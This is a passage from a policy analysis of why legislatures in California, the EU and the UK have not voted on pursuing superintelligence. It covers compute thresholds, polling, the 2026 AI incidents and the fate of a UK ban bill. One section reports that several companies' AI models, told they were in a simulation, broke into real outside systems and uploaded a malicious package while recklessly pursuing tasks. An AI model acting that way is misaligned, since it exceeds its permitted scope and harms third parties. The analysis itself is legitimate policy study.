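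A lower threshold has met some resistance. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵. The bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of disaster, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

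As of early December 2026, California's gap looks more like lag than drift. The Department of Technology's first report is not due until 1 January 2027, and there is no sign that anyone has blocked a bill to lower the threshold. It will become drift if the department recommends a lower threshold and a committee chair refuses to schedule the bill. If the computation needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, a result that took 10²⁶ operations when Newsom signed the law would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ by the report's due date, 15 months later. Even the lower threshold that Anthropic recommends would therefore soon be out of date.

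### How fast legislatures move

The table compares some legislative timetables with the sixfold estimate. The last column shows how far the computing needed for a given result would have fallen over each period.

| Legislative step | Time taken | Fall in computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from its expansion into a transparency bill to signature | 82 days | 1.5-fold |
| Amending the EU AI Act to postpone deadlines | 8 months | 3.4-fold |
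| California, from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53 | 20 months | 19-fold |
| The AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold, from political agreement to full enforcement powers | 32 months | 115-fold |

Ho and colleagues also estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would have grown 16-fold during the 20 months California took to pass a frontier safety law. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this progress is also becoming harder to track.

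Procedure seems to have caused only a small part of California's 20-month delay. Most of that time went to SB 1047, its veto and the expert report that followed. Scott Wiener announced the expanded bill on 9 July 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and it was law by the end of September. Legislators could move quickly once they had a text the governor would sign, so ordinary legislative slowness is a weak explanation for what California's law leaves out.

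### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a fast legislature has to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harmful effects. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

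Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct and to look actively for signs of error. He did not conclude that they should always act early. His advice, like Thierer's default of letting people experiment freely, works less well if the first serious error cannot be undone.

The dilemma can also explain why legislatures have not voted, even if no one suppressed the issue. Legislators may hold back at first because they don't know enough, and later because too many jobs and investments depend on the technology. Business power would matter only in the later period. However, governments have sometimes acted late and succeeded. They removed lead from petrol and phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after industry had relied on both for decades.

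GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, and presents SB 53 as a way to ease it because the law makes companies disclose evidence that legislators can use later. Casper and colleagues recommended process rules for the same reason. But a threshold that excludes most of a leading developer's new models reduces the evidence the law produces.

### Ways to keep a law up to date

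Some laws let officials change the computing threshold without new legislation. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold, unless Parliament or the Council objects, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. If the Commission uses these powers, the Act is much less exposed to drift than SB 53.

California may also come to rely less on the threshold. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state report in November 2026 recommended baseline standards for all AI companies. It also recommended powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A vote on the power to cap self-improvement would come closer to the question of whether to pursue transformative AI than anything California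 has enacted, though officials would then decide when to use it.

Lawmakers can also use measures other than computing. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A Michigan bill has no computing threshold. It would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. But the cost of reaching a given capability falls as algorithms improve, so these dollar amounts would need updating too.

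A threshold based on what a model can do would go out of date more slowly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers set limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks. For example, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a model could become more capable without its loss changing.

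Legislatures can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days. New Zealand's parliament voted 119 to 1 in 2019 to ban most semi-automatic weapons, 26 days after a gunman killed 51 people in Christchurch. Britain's ban on cloned births took less than three weeks.

In each case legislators knew roughly what they wanted to prohibit or permit, and a recent event had given them a reason to hurry. With superintelligence, a response within 26 days might be soon enough only if smaller accidents came first and legislators treated them as a warning.

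## The 2026 AI incidents, public opinion and the first calls for a ban

Legislatures may not have voted on whether to pursue transformative AI because few people asked them to. Few people rank AI among the issues that decide their vote, even though majorities of Americans have said since 2023 that they want AI companies to slow down and, in several surveys, have opposed building superintelligence. The size of these majorities also depends heavily on the alternative that the pollster offers.

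In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. By early September, bills to ban superintelligence were public in Washington and London, and some company leaders soon called for a slowdown themselves.

### What people tell pollsters

Well before the incidents, most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. In February 2026, 63 percent of adults thought so, while 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The share who thought it was too fast was 71 percent in a YouGov (2026) poll in early May. In late September, after the incidents, the share was 64 percent in a survey of 2,140 adults for the Associated Press (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial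 intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

These pollsters did not all offer respondents the same answer choices, so small differences between their results mean little. Quinnipiac University provides a better comparison because it asked the same question in March and September. In September, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Public pessimism about AI seems to have largely predated the incidents.

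*Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (AURN News, 2025) reported that in May 2025, 77 percent of 2,123 adults wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time." The wording favors that answer, since few people would choose to get it wrong. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in a Fox News poll of registered voters that December, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters who preferred a careful approach may not oppose superintelligence, since a company could be careful and still build it.

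Other polls asked about superintelligence directly:

- In September 2023, 63 percent of American voters told the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, that rules should aim to prevent it. Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”* (2023) covered the result.
- In January 2025, 60 percent of British adults supported outlawing AI smarter than humans, in a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI.
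- In October 2025, 64 percent of American adults thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, according to a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop it.
- In September 2026, 68 percent of American voters backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).
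- In October 2026, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

Advocates sometimes claim more than such figures support. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, because only 5 percent favoured unregulated development. He counted everyone who wanted fast development under some rules as an opponent of the race. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) claims that voters overwhelmingly oppose AI's development. But in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), 49.5 percent of respondents disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

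### How the wording changes the answer

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute put several versions of the choice to the same 1,007 likely voters, which provided unusually good evidence of how wording affects answers. The results below come from its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| What the survey offered | For the limit | For the alternative, or against the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
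| The same ban, or compulsory safeguards | 21% | 66% |
| Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% | 8% |

Support for the ban fell from 63 percent of voters when the alternative was no regulation to 21 percent when the alternative was safeguards. Advocates and opponents could therefore each truthfully report a figure that favored their side.

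The question's wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) makes both options sound more attractive than they might be in practice. The ban would make more powerful systems illegal only "for the time being," until research had proved them safe. The safeguards would include preventing AI "from evading human control." People who want a ban usually doubt that anyone knows how to do this, so the wording excludes their main objection. Many of the 66 percent might have answered differently if the question had said that the safeguards could fail.

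The third question has the opposite problem, because it mentions no downside of waiting. People also tend to agree with statements that interviewers read to them. Researchers can partly correct for this by including statements that point the other way. The academic survey *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) included one that opposed regulation among its three statements on slowing AI down. But all three statements on banning advanced AI began with "I support," so that measure probably overstates support.

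When pollsters offer a middle option, most people do not choose a complete stop. Quinnipiac gave adults four choices in September 2026. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The June survey suggests that voters preferred compulsory safeguards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation. If so, whoever chooses which two options reach a vote could decide the result, and the European Parliament was probably close to public opinion, at least in America, when it passed safeguards without considering a ban. Congress has passed neither for frontier developers, which leaves American voters with the option they like least. Weak demand for a ban therefore cannot fully explain why Congress has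 done so little.

### How much the issue counts in elections

In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77 percent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). That same month, almost no one named advances in computers and technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In August and September, after the incidents began to become public, 1 percent did.

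The November midterm elections produced similar results. In a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, 1 percent of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Both findings can be true, because a person can care about several issues and still choose a candidate mainly over the cost of living.

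Voters did act when given a specific question. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres. In many American towns, residents can petition for such a measure without a committee chair's approval. But people oppose data centres for many reasons, including noise and electricity bills, so these votes are weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at the event Mills covered that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" but felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control.

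The parties had no obvious way to gain from the issue either. About 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders. A cautious party leader could reasonably focus on subjects where the party already had an advantage, though some politicians might see the distrust as an opening.

AI's low priority among voters explains why legislators felt little pressure to hold a vote, but it can't fully explain why they didn't hold one, because legislatures vote on many issues that hardly anyone considers when choosing a candidate. In 2001, Gallup found that 88 percent of Americans thought cloning humans was morally wrong. Few people can have based their vote on it, yet the House passed a ban that summer because its leaders wanted one. Low public attention also tends to help business, as Culpepper found with takeover rules, so the polls showing that AI was a low priority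 are compatible with industry influence.

### The incidents as focusing events

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

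In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face.

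In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how such events affect policy. He defines a focusing event by five features, and the AI incidents had only some of them.

| Feature | How well the AI incidents fit |
|---|---|
| It is sudden | Partly: the disclosures came as a surprise, but over several weeks |
| It is uncommon | Well at first, less so once several companies had reported incidents |
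| It does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible | Well, mainly because of what a more capable model might do |
| The harm is concentrated in one place or group | Poorly: a few companies were affected, and no community had visibly suffered |
| The public and policymakers learn of it at the same time | Partly: both learned from the companies, which already knew |

The last feature matters because officials and businesses have little time to prepare their own account of a sudden public disaster. But the companies investigated these incidents first and published the first accounts, which gave them more influence over how people understood what had happened. Brando Benifei objected to this when he complained about OpenAI's blog post.

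Two earlier accidents show why clear causes and harms matter. Congress had argued over oil spill legislation since the 1970s, but it passed a law less than a year and a half after the Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the Alaskan coast in 1989. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did little visible damage, so people could dispute what it meant. Critics saw a near-disaster, while the industry could say the plant had contained most of the radiation.

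The AI incidents resemble Three Mile Island more than the oil spill. People worried about superintelligence can point out that the models kept going despite signs that they were attacking real companies, while those less worried can blame the configuration error and note that tests are supposed to find such problems. Even after the disclosures, a Quinnipiac University poll found that Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent).

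The incidents seem to have affected politicians more than voters. Public opinion on the pace of AI hardly changed, and Gallup's measure rose only to 1 percent. But by the end of September, the president of the European Commission had called for slowing down, and members of two legislatures had proposed bans.

### The campaigns that came first

When the incidents came, organized groups were ready to use them. Campaigners against superintelligence had been preparing for almost two years.

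| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and others propose preventing superintelligence for 20 years, in *A Narrow Path* |
| September 2025 | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill requiring government tests of advanced AI |
| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence |
| November 2025 | Canadian legislators hear warnings about superintelligence |
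| 29 January 2026 | The House of Lords debates a moratorium |
| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic makes its first disclosure |
| By 8 September 2026 | Bills to ban superintelligence are public in the US and the UK |
| Mid-September 2026 | AI company leaders call for a slowdown |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar formally unveil their bill, and technology executives appeal to the United Nations |

The incidents therefore cannot have created the demand for a ban, but they probably made more legislators willing to consider it. This sequence fits Kingdon's theory well, since the advocates had a proposal before the policy window opened.

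The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe, and "strong public buy-in." The second condition is close to a requirement to ask the public whether to proceed, but the statement did not specify how to measure public support. According to Transformer, the signatories included the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, the former Democratic official Susan Rice and Prince Harry, so support was not confined to one party.

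ControlAI worked mainly by asking legislators individually to sign its statements. More than 100 British parliamentarians had signed by December 2025, and some Canadian legislators followed. A signature is a clearer demand than a poll answer because the signer can table a motion, though signing commits the legislator to very little. After the incidents, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot."

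People inside the AI companies had also been warning the public. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. Common Dreams reported that more employees of leading companies spoke out about catastrophic dangers in September 2026. The activists Crenson studied in Gary had no comparable help from inside U.S. Steel.

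The answer to the first of the five tests depends on the date. Before late 2025 there was a widely shared preference and a small campaign, but little sign of a demand that a legislature could have voted on. By September 2026 there were bills, so weak demand alone could no longer explain the absence of a vote, though it might still explain why party leaders did not hurry.

### Companies that asked to slow down

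Ortutay and Sanders noted that by September 2026 some AI industry leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Leaders would be unlikely to do this if the industry were simply suppressing the issue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Ursula von der Leyen borrowed the phrase for her speech to the European Parliament. President Trump opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage.

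The AI companies' behavior in this period is a serious problem for any theory in which a united industry keeps the question off the agenda. U.S. Steel helped keep air pollution off the agenda in Gary, Indiana, by never taking a position, whereas Anthropic published details of its own models' break-ins and asked for rules. The U.S. president was a more visible opponent of slowing down than some of the companies were.

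Sceptics have several reasons to doubt the companies' motives. A slowdown can protect whoever is ahead, especially if the rules are expensive for newcomers. Warning that a product is enormously powerful also advertises it. And a company that proposes its own slowdown can influence what legislators consider, much as the laboratories' safety policies became the starting point for legislation. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

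The first large voluntary step was also modest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. But a delay costs a company money when its competitors keep going, and a single company cannot slow the whole industry by much, even if it is sincere.

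The appeal to the United Nations is just as hard to interpret. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that, on the day Sanders and Casar presented their bill, technology executives urged the UN to act. The UN may be the right venue for slowing a race between countries. But it acts slowly and cannot pass laws that bind American companies, so an executive who wanted to avoid a vote in Congress might also have chosen it.

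Motives matter less if the question is whether companies kept a vote from happening. The companies' calls for a slowdown made it easier to discuss stopping, but they also gave legislators a milder proposal to support without deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence. If the June survey is a good guide, many voters would prefer the milder proposal too. The companies' private statements to legislators about the bills would be better evidence of suppression than their public essays.

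## The Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the UK Parliament

By September 2026, British supporters of a ban on superintelligence had a bill and a sponsor in the governing party, but they lacked time in the House of Commons, where the government controls most of the timetable. A British government can stop most bills without a vote by leaving them off the timetable. It does this to bills on nearly every subject, so we can learn little from the failure of one AI bill without comparing it with other bills.

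### Who controls time in the House of Commons

Under Standing Order No. 14, one of the Commons' permanent rules, government business comes first at every sitting, with some exceptions. In a normal session of about a year, these include 13 Fridays for private members' bills, which are introduced by members who are not ministers. The table shows the main ways those members can raise a subject.

| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
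|---|---|---|
| Private members' ballot | Priority on Fridays for 20 MPs drawn at random | Opponents can talk until time runs out, unless at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate |
| Ten Minute Rule | A ten-minute speech at a busy time of day, and a chance to introduce a bill | The bill waits behind the ballot bills |
| Backbench debate | A debate on a subject chosen by a committee of backbenchers, sometimes with a vote | The result does not bind the government |
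| Opposition day | A debate and vote on an opposition party's motion, on 20 days a session | The result does not bind the government |
| Westminster Hall debate | A debate in a second, smaller chamber | No votes |

Debate on a Friday ends at 2.30 p.m. A clerk then reads out the titles of the bills still waiting, and a single MP, often a government whip, can stop any of them by shouting "Object," without having to give a reason. On one Friday in 2025, MPs stopped bills on inflation targets, proportional representation and climate change in this way, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief.

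A backbench debate can show a government how much support an idea has, even though it can't make law. In October 2011, MPs voted 483 to 111 against a backbench motion for a referendum on EU membership. Eighty-one Conservatives defied their leaders to support it, and 15 months later David Cameron promised a referendum.

### The AI law that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." After winning, the party repeated the promise more cautiously in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, but did not name a bill. British newspapers reported in 2025 that ministers had delayed the law, at first partly to align with the Trump administration and later to write a broader bill that also covered copyright.

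That December, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, reminded his party of the promise and blamed competing priorities for the delay (Sobel, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). When asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, a minister pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

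Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister later that month. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across the government. That may have left no department with a clear duty to produce an AI bill, although Sobel welcomed AI policy's new place in the cabinet.

The promised law would have regulated developers, and nothing in the manifesto suggested a vote on whether to pursue transformative AI. But MPs can propose amendments to a government bill, including one to ban superintelligence, and the government has to find parliamentary time for its own bills. By not introducing the bill, ministers also removed the easiest opportunity for such a vote.

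### Questions in the House of Lords

Peers discussed the dangers of superintelligence at least four times between 8 January and 3 February 2026, always in a form that could not end in a vote. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate by quoting a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that might evade human control, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes parliamentary proceedings. On 3 February, a government whip, Lord Leong, told peers that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), so ministers knew of the forecast and were willing to repeat it.

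On 26 January, Baroness Harding, a Conservative, asked for a commission on superintelligence similar to the one on human embryology. In 1982, the government had asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of that field before much of the science was possible. Harding worried that the AI Security Institute was working out what AI does, "rather than what it should do." The minister, Baroness Lloyd, had already declined to speculate about future legislation. She replied to Harding by describing the institute's scientific work, according to Parallel Parliament.

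The Warnock inquiry is a useful precedent because it led to a vote on the underlying question. The government's embryology bill offered two alternative clauses, one allowing research on embryos and the other banning it. MPs chose between them in 1990 in a free vote, in which parties do not tell their members how to vote. Baroness Lloyd's answer used technical framing by treating a question about what society should allow as one about what the technology can do.

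In October, Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked whether the Lords' procedures could keep up with AI and whether the committee in charge of them would try out a regular slot for AI questions. The Senior Deputy Speaker, Lord Ponsonby, replied that existing procedures were flexible enough and that the committee had no such plans, though it was open to proposals (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is weak evidence that anyone was suppressing the issue, because the slot would have produced answers from ministers but no votes, and peers had repeatedly raised superintelligence without it.

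### What Sobel's bill would have banned

On 8 September 2026, Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Bills introduced this way often have no official text at first, so the draft is the best guide to what their supporters want. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would have had these main effects:

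- Developing superintelligence, whether intentionally or recklessly, would be a crime, as would deploying or operating it. The maximum sentence would be life in prison. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.
- Having AI systems carry out AI research largely on their own would carry the same penalties.
- Developers would have to take precautions against improving four "precursor skills," namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons.
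- Suppliers of computing power that ministers had designated would have to record who their customers were and how much computing each one used.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can evade or overpower the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Unlike the usual definition, this one does not depend on general ability, so it might include a system that was exceptionally good at hacking and little else, and might exclude one that outperformed every scientist.

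A ban based on ability is hard to enforce before a model exists, so ControlAI also restricted the steps that might lead to superintelligence, which makes the draft very broad. If a developer's work had materially improved one of the four skills, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. Models that get better at programming also tend to get better at hacking, so the presumption could apply to much of the work on frontier AI. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

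The ban on automated research would also have affected current work. In November, the AI Security Institute told Burnham that companies were already using AI to build their next models. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban would have applied to some of the world's most advanced AI research unless Google moved it abroad.

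The draft contains mistakes, such as a reference to the wrong subsection in the clause on fines for failing to take precautions. But at second reading, a bill's first full debate, MPs vote only on its principle and leave the details to later stages. Sobel's bill was ready enough for that vote, so the lack of a workable proposal might explain earlier inaction but is a poor explanation for what happened in the autumn of 2026.

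### What happened to the bill

After a Ten Minute Rule speech, another MP may speak against the bill, and the House then decides whether to allow its introduction. MPs allowed Sobel to introduce the bill. There is no sign that they held a division (a recorded vote), and they usually do not at this stage. Allowing a bill's introduction does not commit MPs to supporting it, so they did not decide whether anyone should build superintelligence.

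On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They made up roughly 5 percent of the two houses, which is clear evidence of demand but far short of a majority. According to Sobel, a larger group of more than 125 supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, which is a milder position.

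Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November, but there is no sign that MPs debated it or voted on it that day. Six days later, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru led a debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber, which would have been wrong if Sobel's bill had received a full debate the week before. Most likely the House did not reach the bill in time or an MP objected to it.

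Lake had apparently expected his debate sooner. On 26 October, Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that it would take place that evening. However, UK Parliament's *Order Paper for Monday 26 October 2026* listed no debate on AI in the main chamber or Westminster Hall. The last debate in the chamber was about services for children in care. Lake's debate therefore almost certainly did not take place that day, and its description in November as the first of its kind supports this conclusion.

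The order paper shows that MPs had time for less urgent subjects. The first Westminster Hall debate that morning was about whether to recognize the making and serving of cask ale as part of the nation's cultural heritage. But Westminster Hall debates take no time away from government bills. MPs had also already discussed AI safety there in December 2025, though they could not vote on it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

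On 19 November, Lake urged the government to restrict superintelligence, which he called "runaway machine intelligence," and to regulate the most powerful systems. MPs do not appear to have held a recorded vote. Such a vote would not have bound ministers, but it would have shown how many MPs supported restrictions and made each of them take a public position, as the 2011 vote on Europe did.

### What the committees recommended

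Select committees, which scrutinize the government, can choose their own subjects. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, published a report on AI six days after he introduced his bill. In the report, the committee called for a new law and an oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British policy on frontier AI. Among other problems, the government had no legal right to examine models, no power to halt their deployment and too little control over how companies trained them and used them internally. The committee also found that Britain had not defined how much risk from AI was acceptable.

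Deciding how much risk to accept is close to deciding whether to pursue transformative AI, since a low enough limit would rule out some systems altogether. The committee thought the government, "accountable to Parliament," must make such decisions, informed by research. On that view, ministers would decide and MPs would hold them to account afterwards. The committee could not schedule a bill to close any of the gaps, but the government is expected to reply to select committee reports within two months.

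### The government's reasons

Ministers acknowledged the dangers. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament about the summer's incidents, including one reported by the AI Security Institute. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) also said Britain should be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI." A ban on superintelligence would be hard to reconcile with that aim unless ministers clearly distinguished superintelligence from the advanced AI they wanted Britain to develop.

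The government generally regulates AI at the point of use, through existing regulators. A medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals, for example, and a financial regulator with AI in banks. This works reasonably well for faulty products, because each regulator knows its own field, but it works badly for a model that causes harm before anyone has put it to use, as happened when models broke into outside systems during tests.

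Ministers relied mainly on the AI Security Institute and on targeted measures to address such dangers. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was planning how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. It was also considering how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. In a September letter to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, Narayan had said that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration, which left a ban possible but did not commit the government to a vote on one.

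Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued in a BBC interview on 6 December that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law on frontier AI, and that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that creating a regulator would end the institute's early access to American systems.

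This resembles the rule of anticipated reactions that Crenson described in Gary. If ministers expect companies or the US government to withhold models, the companies can discourage a law without making a threat. But Reynolds stated the fear openly, whereas people in Gary mostly kept quiet about theirs. He may also have been right, since companies have delayed or withheld some AI products in the European Union, partly because of its rules.

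The business committee drew the opposite conclusion about access, pointing out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release. Byrne said that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The disagreement is largely about bargaining power, which depends on how much the companies value British customers and the institute's expertise.

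Reynolds's argument is also stronger against compulsory testing than against a ban on superintelligence, because testing would apply to models that British businesses already want. Sobel's bill would not have stopped anyone from buying an ordinary AI model. Still, a company might hesitate to keep researchers in a country where some of their work could lead to life in prison.

Burnham preferred to seek international rules. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles for the G20, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. He also quoted a warning from the AI Security Institute that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

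An international agreement would answer the objection that Britain cannot act alone, but it would not guarantee MPs a vote. Under a 2010 law, the government must show Parliament a treaty before ratifying it, and the Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. The law does not require the government to provide time for that vote.

### Whether Parliament treated AI differently

Most private members' bills fail, and whether one passes usually depends more on government support than on its subject. In 2022–23, 24 became law, an unusually high number, and nearly all had government support. The table compares some bills that lacked government support.

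| Bill | Route | Government's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legalizing abortion, 1966–67 | Ballot | Neutral, but provided extra time | Became law |
| Assisted dying, 2024–25 | First place in the ballot | Neutral | Passed the Commons, 314–291 |
| Proportional representation, 2024–25 | Ten Minute Rule | Against | Introduced after a 138–136 vote, then blocked by objections |
| AI regulation, 2023–24 | Introduced in the Lords | Against | Passed the Lords, then lapsed at the general election |
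| Superintelligence ban, 2026 | Ten Minute Rule | Against | No sign of a vote at second reading |

The bill on proportional representation is the most similar to Sobel's. It took the same route against the government's wishes and had won a recorded vote, but it got no further. This is good evidence that the government did not single out superintelligence; the ordinary rules were enough to stop Sobel's bill.

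The bills on abortion and assisted dying show that Parliament can vote on divisive moral questions that ministers would rather not decide. In both cases the sponsor did well in the ballot and the government stayed neutral, advantages that Sobel did not have. Burnham could have offered MPs a free vote on superintelligence, as the government did on embryo research, so the lack of time was partly his choice.

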